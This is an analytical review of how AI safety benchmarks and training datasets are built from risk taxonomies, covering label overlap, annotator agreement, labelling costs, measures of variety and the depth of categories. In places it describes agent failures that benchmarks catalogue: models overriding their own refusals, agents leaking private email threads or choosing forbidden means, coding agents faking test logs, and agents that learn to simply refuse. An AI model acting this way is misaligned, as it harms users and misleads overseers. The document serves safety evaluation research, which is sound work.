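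Fraud, sexual content, social stereotypes and system intrusion were heavily overrepresented among the sorted prompts, while self-harm, crimes involving animals and violations of personal data were heavily underrepresented. There was about one prompt on self-harm for every three on fraud. After Xie and colleagues removed duplicates and poor-quality prompts, many categories had fewer than ten left, so they wrote new ones. Only 26 of the final 440 prompts are identical to prompts in the earlier datasets.

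A dataset with a single heading for illegal activities could have looked full while containing mostly fraud. That is good evidence for fine annotation labels, which require only a sorting model and some reading. It is weaker evidence for fine generation categories, because the ten datasets came from different teams with different methods, and their gaps are not evidence of what one language model would do with a broad instruction. "Unbalanced" here means only unequal, and equal shares are not obviously right. If users ask for help with fraud much more often than with cruelty to animals, a training set might reasonably reflect that, or it might weight both by severity instead.

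### How much the categories overlap

The 44 categories of SORRY-Bench are not entirely separate. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, a benchmark for content moderation, measured how similar they are. The calculation uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Dong and colleagues average the embeddings of all the prompts in a category to get its centre. For two categories with centres a and b, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

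similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A score of 1 means the centres point in the same direction, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles, which usually means the subjects are unrelated. The most similar pair in SORRY-Bench is system intrusion and malware generation, at 0.2892. Political belief and extremist content come next, at 0.2733. The average over all pairs is 0.1099.

Dong and colleagues call the most similar categories "nearly indistinguishable" and argue that they force a model to choose arbitrarily. That is too strong for a score of 0.29 on a scale where identical centres score 1. Their comparison with their own benchmark is also weaker than it looks, because the two highest scores come from different numbers of pairs. Their 12 categories make 66 pairs, and the highest score among their single-label examples is 0.1676, while 44 categories make 946 pairs. The maximum of 946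 scores tends to be higher than the maximum of 66, even if the categories are equally distinct. The averages, 0.1099 and 0.0932, are much closer.

The appendix that reports the scores does not name the embedding model, and typical scores vary a lot between models. Ten prompts per category are also too few for a reliable average. More fundamentally, the centres of two categories can lie far apart even when some prompts fit both, and two categories can share a subject but call for different behaviour. For example, a request to forward a whole email thread and a request to forward one attachment would probably have very similar embeddings.

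The pairs at the top of the list make sense, however. Someone who breaks into a computer often wants to run malware on it, and political opinion shades into extremism. More data would not separate these categories, because the activities overlap.

The training data of *SingGuard-NSFA* indicates overlap more directly. Its 426,730 risky queries carry 520,989 labels from only five domains, or about 1.2 labels per query. One domain, prompt injection and jailbreaks, describes a method of attack, and the other four describe what the attacker wants, so a query can easily belong to both kinds. Broad categories can therefore overlap a good deal if they describe different aspects of a risk. ATBench avoids this problem by using separate lists for the source of the risk, the failure and the harm.

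Overlapping categories cause problems for datasets that allow only one label per example. Dong and colleagues criticize SORRY-Bench on these grounds, along with AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark that takes its risk categories from regulations and company policies. In their own test set, 81% of the unsafe texts break more than one rule. But they built many of those texts by merging simpler ones, so the figure doesn't measure how common this is in ordinary content.

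### Fourteen categories against forty-four

A coarse list may do nearly as well as a fine one for the narrower job of comparing models. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 small models with 70 harmful questions, five in each of 14 risk categories. To check that the result did not depend on this small set, they also tested the models on SORRY-Bench's 440 questions. They grouped both sets of categories under SORRY-Bench's four broad domains and compared how often each model answered harmful questions from the two sets in each domain.

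The models ranked in much the same order on the short and long tests. The correlation between the two was 0.94 for help with crimes. For advice that a model is not qualified to give, it was 0.75, so the short test accounts for a little over half of the variation between models on the long one. This is enough to separate models that often give such advice from those that rarely do, but not to rank two similar models. The short test costs about a sixth as much.

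This agrees with the result from survey sampling that a few strata give most of the available precision for an overall rate. The models also differed greatly in how often they refused, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The number of questions changed along with the number of categories, so the lower correlation for advice could come from fewer questions, fewer categories, or the way the two lists divide up advice. Drawing 70 questions from SORRY-Bench's 44 categories and comparing the results with those from the 14 categories would help separate these explanations.

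## Whether people and models can tell fine categories apart

An annotation label is useful only if two careful readers would usually give it to the same scenario. Researchers test this by having several people label the same items independently and measuring inter-annotator agreement. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two people choose the same label, but it includes matches that happen by chance. For example, two annotators who each mark 90% of items "unsafe" without reading them will agree on about 82% of them.

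Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. If p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the invented example below, two annotators sort 100 scenarios into three leaves.

| Annotator 1 ↓ / Annotator 2 → | Whole thread | Whole folder | Deleted files | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
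| Whole thread | 18 | 10 | 2 | 30 |
| Whole folder | 10 | 18 | 2 | 30 |
| Deleted files | 2 | 2 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 18 + 18 + 36 = 72 scenarios. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.34, so kappa is 0.38 / 0.66, or about 0.58. If the builder merges the two sharing leaves, 20 disagreements disappear, which raises raw agreement to 92% and kappa to 0.83.

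Merging leaves never lowers raw agreement, because annotators who chose the same leaf still agree after the merge. This makes raw agreement a poor guide to which leaves to merge. Merging "whole folder" with "deleted files" makes little sense, but it still raises raw agreement to 76%. Kappa falls to 0.43, because chance agreement rises much more than raw agreement does.

*AgentBoundary* (2026), a safety test for agents that use tools, had annotators score helpfulness from 0 to 3. They gave the same score 49.6% of the time and scores within one point of each other 68.2% of the time. Two people picking scores evenly at random would do so 25% and 62.5% of the time, so the 68.2% figure is probably weaker evidence of real agreement than the 49.6% figure.

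Correcting for chance also changes comparisons between short and long lists of labels. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three people labeled each of 243 thoughts and actions from agent runs. Raw agreement was 0.889 on whether an action was safe and 0.771 over all the labels, some of which had more options. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but allows more than two annotators, was 0.759 and 0.742 respectively, so most of the gap in raw agreement was due to chance.

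Some detailed labels produce much lower agreement even after correcting for chance. In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026), three pairs of annotators reached kappas of 0.74 to 0.82 on a yes-or-no label, but only 0.08 to 0.25 on a structured score covering five aspects of a request's intent. The two labels also measure different things, so detail may not be the only reason for the gap.

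### How possible confusions multiply

An annotator choosing from a flat list of V labels could confuse any of V(V − 1)/2 pairs. That is 45 pairs for ten labels, 946 for the 44 topics of SORRY-Bench, 364,231 for Opir's 854 leaves, and more than four million for HaloGuard's 2,940 subcategories.

The problem is smaller than these counts suggest, because they include pairs that nobody is likely to confuse, such as arson and a leaked payroll. Most confusions should be between siblings, meaning leaves in the same middle category. Opir has about seven leaves per middle category, which makes roughly 2,600 sibling pairs, or less than 1% of all pairs. That is still far too many for a person to write a rule for each pair.

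Labelling one level at a time avoids most of the comparisons. An annotator using Opir's tree would choose among 16 broad areas, then about eight middle categories, then about seven leaves, reading about 31 options instead of 854. But an early error makes the final leaf wrong too. If each of the three choices is right 90% of the time, the final leaf is right only 73% of the time. For example, if an agent forwards Tom's whole email thread to another firm and the annotator files the run under "business secrets" instead of "privacy", the annotator never sees the leaf for forwarding whole threads. Letting annotators go back up the tree would help, but they would have to read more options.

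Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, measured agreement at each level of generated software-engineering taxonomies. Several language models independently assigned each item to a leaf, and the researchers compared the choices level by level. Alpha tended to fall at deeper levels. Raw agreement on a tree can't rise with depth, for the same reason that merging categories can't lower it, but alpha could have held steady. Agreement was also higher for taxonomies whose categories overlapped less, though the correlation was only 0.31. These taxonomies sort things like coding errors, so the size of the effect may not carry over to risks.

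### Reviewers who disagreed at the third level

People can also disagree about which categories belong in the tree. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) built three-level taxonomies of sensitive subjects, from which a model wrote test queries. Eleven researchers reviewed the first two levels for accuracy, completeness, specificity and relevance, with three reviewers per item, and agreed at least 90% of the time. At the third level, the paper reports "significant disagreement" but gives no figure. It says this disagreement made it impractical to scale manual annotation to every new evaluation.

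This is only indirect evidence about labelling, because the reviewers judged the categories rather than sorting scenarios into them. NodeSyn's third level also consists of keywords. One branch runs from "heritage" to "culinary" to "recipes", and experts could easily choose different words for the last level. They might agree more on a leaf with a full definition, such as forwarding a whole thread when the user asked for one attachment.

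Rashid and colleagues kept the third level, which they found made the test queries harder, and tuned a model to write it. They had 2,576 expert-written examples and used 80% of them for training. They measured overlap with the experts' terms by Jaccard similarity, the number of shared terms divided by the number of distinct terms across both lists. Tuning raised the average from 0.54 to 0.70. Four reviewers then rated taxonomies for 531 topics in education and culture, without knowing which model had written each one. The tuned model scored 88% for accuracy and the base model 60%.

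The categories improved a lot, but this doesn't settle the disagreement. The tuned model learned to write third-level categories like those of the experts who supplied its examples, and other experts might still object to them. The examples also included education and culture, so the gain could be smaller on subjects the examples didn't cover.

### Sixteen behaviours merged into two

*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how much harder it is for automatic monitors to use fine labels. It applies 16 labels to individual sentences in the written reasoning of models that mostly go along with harmful requests. These include "refusal suppression", where the model sees that it should refuse but overrides this, and "performative safety", where it adds a warning but still gives the harmful content.

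Kakkar and colleagues merged the 16 labels into six groups (four types of harmful behaviour, plus safety-preserving and neutral), then three (harmful, safety-preserving and neutral), then two (harmful and safe). They scored each monitor by macro F1. F1 combines the share of a monitor's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

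Scores rose as the labels merged. The table shows both ends of the range for three methods that read a model's internal activations, each tested on four models.

| Method | Macro F1, 16 labels | Macro F1, two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (a simple trained classifier) | 0.46–0.50 | Above 0.85 |
| Recursive feature machine (a more flexible classifier) | 0.25–0.38 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Difference of means (compares average activations) | 0.30–0.42 | 0.70–0.80 |

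Only part of this drop, which Kakkar and colleagues call a collapse, comes from having more labels to choose from. A monitor that guessed at random would score nearly 0.5 with two groups and about 0.04 with 16 labels, so 0.48 on the fine labels is well above chance. The linear probes also had the right label among their top five in about 97% of cases, which suggests that they usually confuse a label with only a few others. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), which compares models with people at marking passages of text, likewise found that models mainly confuse related categories.

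Training on the fine labels helped. A small Llama model trained this way scored 0.64 on all 16, compared with 0.56 for the best general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with examples in its prompt. Human annotators also did fairly well. Two groups of four, who had passed a screening test and worked from written rules for telling similar labels apart, reached Fleiss' kappas (the version of kappa for more than two people) of 0.74 and 0.80 on 691 sentences. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full dataset, so a monitor's score mostly measures how well it matches Claude's labels.

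### Diagnosing what went wrong in an agent's run

The gap between people and models is much wider for whole agent runs. *AgentDoG* tested how often its guard models gave the right source, failure and harm labels to the 250 unsafe runs in an early version of ATBench. *ATBench* later repeated the test on 497 longer runs with more delayed dangers and had three graduate students label 50 of them. The table gives the percentage of labels that matched the benchmark's.

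| | Source of risk | Way of failing | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| Uniform guessing | 12.5 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| Early version: AgentDoG, 7B model | 81.2 | 28.8 | 59.2 |
| Early version: best general model for each | 41.6 | 22.4 | 38.0 |
| Later version: AgentDoG, 4B model | 46.8 | 16.5 | 40.6 |
| Later version: GPT-5.4 | 33.6 | 13.5 | 30.2 |
| Later version: people | 84.7 | 67.3 | 84.7 |

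The number of labels explains only part of this. The students did as well on the ten harms as on the eight sources, but everyone had trouble with the 14 ways of failing. *ATBench* attributes that trouble partly to close boundaries between those categories, so people would probably disagree on some of the cases the models got wrong. But 16.5% is so far below 67.3% that ambiguity can't be the main explanation.

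Models often detect that a run is unsafe but label the failure with a more familiar category. When an agent chose a malicious tool in one run, all four of the evaluators that *ATBench* examined closely judged the run unsafe, but none named the malicious tool as the failure. They chose broader categories such as "unconfirmed or over-privileged action". GPT-5.4 identified 73.8% of the cases in which the user was the source of the risk, but almost none of those in which a tool was secretly malicious.

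The early benchmark is also an imperfect standard. Four models, including GPT-5.2, voted on its labels, and people settled ties and reviewed the runs where the models disagreed about safety. GPT-5.2 later matched the final source label only 41.6% of the time. Either the vote often failed to produce a majority, or GPT-5.2's answers depended heavily on how the question was asked.

### When several labels apply

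*ATBench* requires one primary label from each list. The source is the earliest factor that made the situation unsafe, the failure is the dominant unsafe behaviour, and the harm is the main consequence. If several labels are plausible, annotators choose the one most central to the causal chain.

This keeps the counts simple but hides other failures in the same case. An agent that forwards Tom's whole thread has taken an over-privileged action, disclosed information without authorisation, and used a harmless tool in a way that breaches privacy. *ATBench* has a separate failure category for each. Whichever label the annotator picks, the dataset will not record the case as an example of the other two, and a guard model that predicts either of those will be marked wrong. *ATBench* acknowledges that the rule can miss valid secondary interpretations.

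Annotators can reach high agreement without this rule. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) sorts 547 reported failures of coding agents into 33 types and lets each report have several. Two annotators reached kappas of 0.93 and 1.00 with the lead author. They had first worked through 100 reports together, and the definitions are precise. "Deception", for example, requires an unsupported claim that the agent did something, while "fabrication" also requires forged evidence, such as a fake test log. The two checks used only 30 and 39 reports, though, so many of the 33 types may have appeared once or not at all. The result shows that trained people can apply a few dozen well-defined labels, but it is weak evidence about the rare ones.

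### What labelling costs

Models have made labelling far cheaper, though prices vary widely with the task. For one task in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, crowdworkers cost about $500 per 1,000 texts, compared with $3.60 for OpenAI's o3-mini. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), each example labelled by three crowdworkers cost £0.41. The paper estimates about $0.36 per example for GPT-5.2 Pro and at most $0.0025 for a model run on the researchers' own hardware. Claude's labels for all 56,931 sentences in *HarmThoughts* cost $22.38.

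Expert labor is still expensive. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) puts the staff time for annotating and settling disagreements at about €6,300, for a fairly small dataset with some fine-grained categories. Nakashima and colleagues cite a project that spent 328 person-hours building two taxonomies from 687 coding errors, or nearly half an hour per error.

None of these projects varied the number of categories while holding everything else fixed, so their results don't show how much each extra label costs. For models, we can make a rough estimate by assuming that each definition takes 50 tokens (the units in which providers charge for text) and a run takes 3,950, the average in *ATBench*. At GPT-5.2 Pro's price of $21 per million input tokens, a prompt defining all 854 of Opir's leaves costs about $0.98 per run. Going level by level costs about $0.28, even though the model reads the run three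 times. Providers often charge less for repeated text, which would narrow the gap.

Labels made by models still need checking. On a plain "unsafe" label, *Chain of Risk* (2026) found kappas of 0.71 and 0.74 between model judges and people, and on its full scale the models matched people about as often as people matched one another. Given the diagnosis results, it would be risky to assume the same for fine labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found no significant link between agreement among human annotators and the risk that model-made labels lead researchers to wrong conclusions, so a model may still mislabel a category that people apply consistently.

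### Labels known in advance

Generation categories may not need an annotator, because the label is set before the scenario is written. If the pipeline requests a scenario about forwarding a whole thread, that request supplies the label, and nobody has to tell 854 leaves apart. The audit of *ATBench* partly supports this argument. Five reviewers checked all 1,000 runs and changed 165 of the roughly 1,490 fine labels on unsafe runs. They left about 89% of the labels unchanged, which is much better than any model managed by reading the finished runs.

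But the reviewers corrected labels on 129 runs, about a quarter of the unsafe ones, while only five runs needed a different safe-or-unsafe verdict. The pipeline had already filtered out runs whose content did not fit their labels. AgentDoG's similar filters discard about 48% of what its pipeline generates, though not only for mismatched labels. The reviewers could also see the existing labels, which probably made them more willing to accept those labels. They changed about 13% of the labels for how the agent failed, whereas the students who labelled runs from scratch chose a different label from the final one 33% of the time.

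Scenarios can drift further as a pipeline reworks them. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety test, showed people an item with its risk category and the relevant rule, and asked whether the item broke the rule. Their answers matched the dataset's label 88.1% of the time for the original queries, 82.8% for rewritten ones and 72.6% for models' responses. Drift is only one possible explanation, since responses may be harder to judge.

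More detailed instructions should reduce drift. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) has a specification for each of 16 risk subcategories that includes how the agent fails, the boundary it must respect, and examples of safe and risky behaviour. Experts then wrote seven full scenarios for each subcategory, a model wrote 100 more, and filters reduced those 100 to 60. This is manageable for 16 subcategories, but 854 would need almost 6,000 expert-written scenarios before the model generated any.

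Checking whether a scenario fits its intended leaf is easier than choosing a leaf from the whole tree, because it is a yes-or-no question. But this check misses overlap, since a scenario can fit both its own leaf and a sibling. To find overlap, a builder can hide the labels on a sample of scenarios and have someone sort them among the sibling leaves. In a tree like Opir's, that means choosing from about seven options.

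## Whether deeper categories produce more varied and harder scenarios

A language model draws each word from a probability distribution, and separate requests with the same prompt start from the same distribution, regardless of what the model wrote for earlier requests. Suppose a request for a "privacy harm" has a 40% chance of producing a scenario about a stalker and a 0.1% chance of producing one about a carelessly forwarded email thread. A hundred separate requests would then produce about 40 stalker scenarios and have only about a 10% chance of producing even one about a forwarded email thread.

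Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TREESYNTH*, attribute this kind of repetition to the model's biases and to prompts that hardly vary. A builder can raise the model's temperature setting, which makes unlikely words more likely, but according to the paper this lowers quality. A builder can also change the prompt, for example by naming a narrower category, or show the model its earlier scenarios and ask for something different.

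Builders disagree about whether to show the generator earlier scenarios. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a framework that generates tests from a risk taxonomy, withholds them because a model given them may produce only minor variations. A separate critic checks for variety afterwards. Davidson and colleagues show the generator earlier attempts when they need very many examples per category. Both approaches could be right, since the framework asks for only one scenario per pairing of a risk with a type of scenario, which leaves little room for repetition within a pairing. However, its prompts include seed examples, which could also lead the model to produce minor variations on them.

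### Measures of variety

Most measures of variety start from embeddings. The cosine distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so identical texts have a distance of 0. For each dataset, Davidson and colleagues take 1,000 examples and average the distance over all 499,500 pairs. They also group each example with its ten nearest neighbours and average the distances within those groups, which shows how much similar examples differ.

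Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, a toolkit for judging synthetic agent data, use the Vendi Score. It starts from a table of similarities between all m examples, divides every entry by m, and takes the eigenvalues λ of the result:

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The score is 1 if all the examples are identical and m if no two have anything in common, so it can be read loosely as the number of distinct examples.

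These measures can rank the same datasets differently. In the invented comparison below, the first dataset has 100 copies of each of ten scenarios, and any two of the ten are 0.5 apart. The second has 1,000 different scenarios on one theme, and any two of them are 0.2 apart.

| Measure | Ten scenarios, 100 copies each | 1,000 variations on one theme |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance, all pairs | 0.45 | 0.20 |
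| Average distance, nearest neighbours | 0 | 0.20 |
| Vendi Score | 5.3 | 6.6 |

The dataset with only ten scenarios looks more than twice as varied by the first measure. The second measure detects the copies. None of the three measures shows whether the 1,000 variations teach different lessons.

For agents, it can help to compare actions as well as words. Wang, Maddi and colleagues count how many tool calls they must add, remove or replace to turn one sequence into another, then divide by the length of the longer sequence. If we compare only tool names, "read, save, send" is the same sequence for a lease and an invoice, so swapping the documents adds no variety. Turning that sequence into "read, forward" takes one removal and one replacement, so the distance is 2/3, or about 0.67.

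A dataset can also score well on variety because it has become less realistic. Wang, Maddi and colleagues masked words in real instructions and had a model fill the gaps. As they masked a larger share of the words, variety rose, but the proportion of instructions that still resembled real ones fell from nearly all to almost none.

In another test, the researchers removed most of the examples for half the attraction types in a travel dataset, then tried to restore the balance by swapping keywords. The combined variety score rose from 0.48 to 0.65, but the share of valid examples fell from 100% to 82%, because a request for sporting attractions might now get a reply about museums or concerts. Having GPT-4o-mini write new examples for those types raised the variety score to 0.70 and kept 99% of examples valid. A category label therefore has to shape the whole scenario, including the environment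 and what the tools return.

Davidson and colleagues also measure variety at each level of the taxonomy by the share of nodes that have at least one example. A model, given the full taxonomy, assigns each example to the most relevant node. This measure is easier to act on than an average distance because it identifies which nodes have no examples.

However, the measure favours data generated from the same tree. If the prompt contains "forwarding a whole thread", the scenario will probably be labelled with that node. A dataset from elsewhere gets no credit for covering a risk that the tree omits. The measure also relies on a model to assign fine labels, which models often do badly for agent runs.

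### Shallow and deep sampling in Simula

Davidson and colleagues used these measures to compare five versions of Simula. They built detailed taxonomies for each task, then varied how much of those taxonomies each version could use.

| Version | Levels it samples from | Varied instructions within a category | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Top only | No | No |
| Local | Top only | Yes | No |
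| Global | All | No | No |
| Local + Global | All | Yes | No |
| Full system | All | Yes | Yes |

The Baseline turns a combination of top-level categories directly into an example. Local first has the model write a more specific instruction, which for "privacy harm" might describe a scenario about a letting agency's assistant who handles tenancy papers. Local also makes half of these instructions more complex. Global skips the instruction step but can draw on narrower categories.

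Sampling from deeper levels was crucial for raising the average distance between examples across the whole dataset. Varied instructions increased the distance between nearest neighbours compared with the Baseline. The two effects were generally additive. This is roughly as expected, because narrower categories spread the examples over more subjects and varied instructions separate examples on the same subject. The critic made no significant difference to variety.

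The additive effect suggests that builders who have already improved their prompts can still get more variety across the dataset by using deeper categories. The tasks included cybersecurity questions, law exams and school mathematics, but none involved agent scenarios.

The comparison also doesn't show how deep to go. Global samples from every level of the tree, so the second level might provide nearly all of the gain. Finding out would require versions that stop at two, three and four levels. We can't credit all of Local's effect to varied instructions either, because Local also makes some of them more complex.

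The deeper version needs up to five times as many model calls per example as the Baseline, so a builder could generate up to five times as many examples with the Baseline for the same number of calls. If most of the extra examples were repeats, the deeper version would keep its advantage in variety, but Davidson and colleagues measured variety on samples of equal size, so their results don't show how many would be repeats.

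Davidson and colleagues also compared the synthetic data with real datasets. The real data was sometimes more varied and sometimes less varied by embedding distance, but it almost always covered fewer of the taxonomy's nodes. They infer that the real data misses large parts of each subject, assuming that their taxonomies describe the subject comprehensively. That is a big assumption because a model wrote both the taxonomies and the synthetic data. Coverage of a taxonomy written by an independent expert would be better evidence.

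### How TreeSynth divides a subject

TreeSynth, the system that Wang, Chen and colleagues built, works out each division from examples. Starting with a description of the whole task, GPT-4o carries out these steps:

1. Write ten examples that are as different from one another as possible.
2. Choose the one criterion that best separates them, such as the type of mathematical operation, and sort each example under exactly one value of it.
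3. Add the values that the ten examples missed. If they used only addition and subtraction, for instance, the model might add square roots.
4. Turn each value into a child category and repeat the process for each child, down to a maximum depth.

Some criteria have endless values. If a criterion has more than ten, TreeSynth creates a single open-ended child and draws a value at random whenever it needs one. In the privacy branch, forwarding a lease, an invoice or a payslip would then share one leaf, and the document could still vary. The cap limits the tree's width, while depth is a setting, with four levels for mathematics and code and three for SimpleToM, a set of stories about what characters know and how they will act.

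The model generates ten examples for each leaf from a prompt that lists all the values on the path from the top. A full tree with four levels and ten children per category has 10,000 leaves, which gives 100,000 examples, the size of the mathematics and coding datasets. Each level adds a new criterion, so a leaf might combine fractions, a sports setting and a four-step solution. This is more like combining items from several short lists than narrowing one risk, as the levels in the privacy branch do.

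Two leaves with different names can still produce similar examples, because the model is only told to make them mutually exclusive. Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that mutually exclusive leaves guarantee variety, but they still compared every pair of coding examples and filtered out pairs whose wording overlapped too much.

The table gives each dataset's average cosine similarity, so lower numbers mean more variety. "Original" is an existing dataset. The "Broad prompt" method repeats a general request, and Evol-Instruct uses a model to rewrite existing examples into new or more complex ones.

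| Task | Original | Broad prompt | Evol-Instruct | TreeSynth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Code | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| SimpleToM | – | 0.42 | – | 0.23 |

The broad prompt is the most useful comparison because it is nearly identical to TreeSynth's prompt without the list of values. Its mathematics version also asks for questions that are "diverse and distinct from one another", so TreeSynth's questions are less similar because its prompt tells the model how they should differ. This is good evidence that broad instructions lead to repetition, though again not for agent scenarios.

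Wang, Chen and colleagues report a gain in variety of up to 45.2%. This matches the fall in average similarity from 0.42 to 0.23 on SimpleToM, where the broad prompt was the only alternative. On the other tasks, similarity fell by 10% for school mathematics, 25% for competition mathematics and 24% for code compared with the best alternative, and by 22%, 59% and 41% compared with the broad prompt. A builder with good existing examples should probably expect a smaller gain than one who starts with a single general request. Because these percentages describe average similarity, a 45% reduction doesn't mean 45% more kinds of scenario.

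These comparisons test a tree of fixed depth against other methods. They support dividing a task in some systematic way, but they can't show whether the fourth level was worth adding, because none of them compares a deep tree with a shallow one.

### The third level in NodeSyn

Rashid and colleagues tested depth more directly, but they measured how often the queries made models fail, not how varied the queries were. They generated one set of queries from the first two levels of NodeSyn's taxonomies and another from all three, and sent both to four chat models. For medical advice, a model failed if it answered without any disclaimer. For self-harm, it failed if another model rated its reply harmful or risky, for example for giving too much detail about methods. The table shows average failure rates.

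| Source of the queries | Medical advice | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Broad prompt to a language model | 6.53% | 5.06% |
| People | 23.62% | 7.89% |
| NodeSyn, two levels | 24.86% | 13.76% |
| NodeSyn, three levels | 29.78% | 16.47% |

Adding the third level raised the failure rate for every model on both subjects. The increases ranged from half a percentage point to about six points, and the average increase was statistically significant for both subjects (p = 0.0027 for medical advice and p = 0.0076 for self-harm).

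These p-values overstate the evidence. The test pools the answers of all four models, but the models answered the same queries, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. In the worst case, with all four failing on the same queries, the p-values would rise to about 0.08 and 0.11. The models failed at different rates, so that case is impossible, and the true values are probably between these and the reported ones.

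A more serious problem is that the third level came from the tuned model, whose expert-written examples included 327 on health or medical advice and 127 on self-harm or suicide. The comparison therefore adds depth and expert knowledge at the same time. A third level from the untuned model might have helped less, or not at all. Rashid and colleagues conclude that the results confirm the need for a further layer "fine-tuned with domain expertise", but to separate the effect of the layer from that of the expertise, they needed to have the untuned model write its own third level too.

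The two-level queries already account for more than three quarters of the increase from the broad prompt to the full NodeSyn system. Not all of that comes from the taxonomy, because NodeSyn also gives the generator details such as user groups, countries and a use case. Still, a builder who can make only one improvement would probably gain more from a detailed two-level prompt than from a third level.

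The queries may have succeeded because they were less obvious. Rashid and colleagues found that the NodeSyn and human-written queries were more implicit. The broad prompt for medical advice explicitly asked for urgency and an attempt to get around a refusal, yet its queries rarely succeeded. An agent faces the same difficulty in the lease scenario, where nobody asks for anything harmful.

But a higher failure rate doesn't always mean a better test. Queries about malpractice liability and emergency protocols contributed most of the medical failures. Someone who asks about malpractice liability may want legal information, and answering without a medical disclaimer hardly seems dangerous. Some of the increase could therefore come from harmless answers that the scoring rule marks as failures.

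All of these queries were for testing chat models. Someone training an agent needs scenarios that the agent sometimes gets wrong, along with a clear account of the right action. A harder query doesn't necessarily come with that account.

Simula offers some separate evidence on difficulty. A model scored examples in small batches, and Davidson and colleagues converted the scores into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Deeper sampling and varied instructions each generally added a different kind of complexity. On school mathematics, however, greater variety could lower complexity, so deeper categories may not always produce harder scenarios.

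### Near-duplicates in agent scenarios

None of these experiments measured how often agent scenarios repeat at different taxonomy depths. Projects that generate such scenarios usually describe how they filter out near-duplicates, but repetition rates for each level are hard to find.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents choose forbidden means to reach a goal, has one of the more explicit filters for similar scenarios. For each agent role, it links scenarios whose descriptions share too many distinctive words. It then removes the scenario with the greatest total similarity to the scenarios linked to it, and repeats this until no links remain. If too few scenarios are left, the pipeline generates more, up to a maximum number of attempts. A builder could run the same procedure at several levels of a taxonomy, starting with the same number of scenarios at each, and record how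 many remain.

In ForesightSafety-SAGE, Jia and colleagues filter scenarios by more than wording, limiting how many they keep in each subcategory that share similar domains, themes or tool behaviour. Their taxonomy has only two levels, but its scenarios can be very specific. In one scenario under "misleading context vulnerability", an agent has to process a building permit whose summary states that every inspection passed, while the records show that the fire inspection is still pending.

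Much of that detail probably comes from the written specification and the seven expert examples in the prompt, which a builder can add without dividing the category further. But using the same seven examples every time may reduce variety. Wang, Maddi and colleagues warn that fixed examples have this effect and suggest drawing them at random.

Both filters work mainly within a category, so they can miss repeated scenarios when narrow leaves overlap. A builder can find those repeats only by comparing scenarios across leaves.

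## Whether deeper categories make the trained model safer

A builder could settle this question with one experiment. They would generate four training sets from a single risk taxonomy, each using categories from a different level. The generator, tools, filters, number of finished scenarios and method of writing the desired behaviour would stay the same. The builder would then train several copies of one agent on each set, changing only the random seed between copies, and give every copy the same test.

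The test should include categories that none of the training sets contain. Suppose the builder holds out "forwarding a whole thread when the user asked for one attachment". The builder has to delete that leaf and also remove any matching scenarios from all four training sets, because the generator can still write them from the broader category "disclosure of personal data". Holding out an entire branch, such as physical safety, would also help, since an agent might apply a lesson about shared folders to email threads but not to less similar risks. People or a model other than the generator should write the test scenarios. Otherwise the agents trained on the deepest set could score best because the test resembles their training data.

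The test also needs benign versions of the risky tasks, to detect agents that have simply learned to refuse. For each risky task, the builder should record whether the agent finished the legitimate part of the task.

The test has to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 900

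independent test scenarios. That is less daunting than it used to be. *AgentDoG 1.5* describes simulated environments for training agents that need about a hundredth of the memory and start-up time of the usual software containers, so that one eight-core machine can run more than 10,000 of them at once.

The builder also has to decide whether an equal budget means the same number of scenarios or the same amount of compute. If deeper categories need more model calls per scenario, or lose more scenarios to the filters, then comparing equal numbers of scenarios leaves out the extra compute they use. Running the comparison both ways would be fairest.

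The training studies below each test a narrower question than whether deeper categories make the trained model safer. Simula comes closest. It varied depth independently, but trained a model to answer questions rather than an agent to act.

### Depth with and without varied instructions

Davidson and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate up to 512,000 items per dataset, and trained Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, on them. They trained each configuration with ten seeds and averaged the accuracy on existing test sets. Two tasks were about cybersecurity, and the others were law exams (LEXam), school mathematics (GSM8k), and questions on mathematics, physics and computer science in three languages.

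Four of Simula's versions form a two-by-two comparison of category depth and varied instructions.

| | Top-level categories only | Categories from all levels |
|---|---|---|
| One direct prompt | Baseline: scaled worst overall | Global: no better than Baseline on LEXam, and scaled slightly worse on GSM8k |
| Varied instructions | Local: levelled off early on one cybersecurity task, and did poorly on the other with little data | Local + Global: improved results on every dataset at every size |

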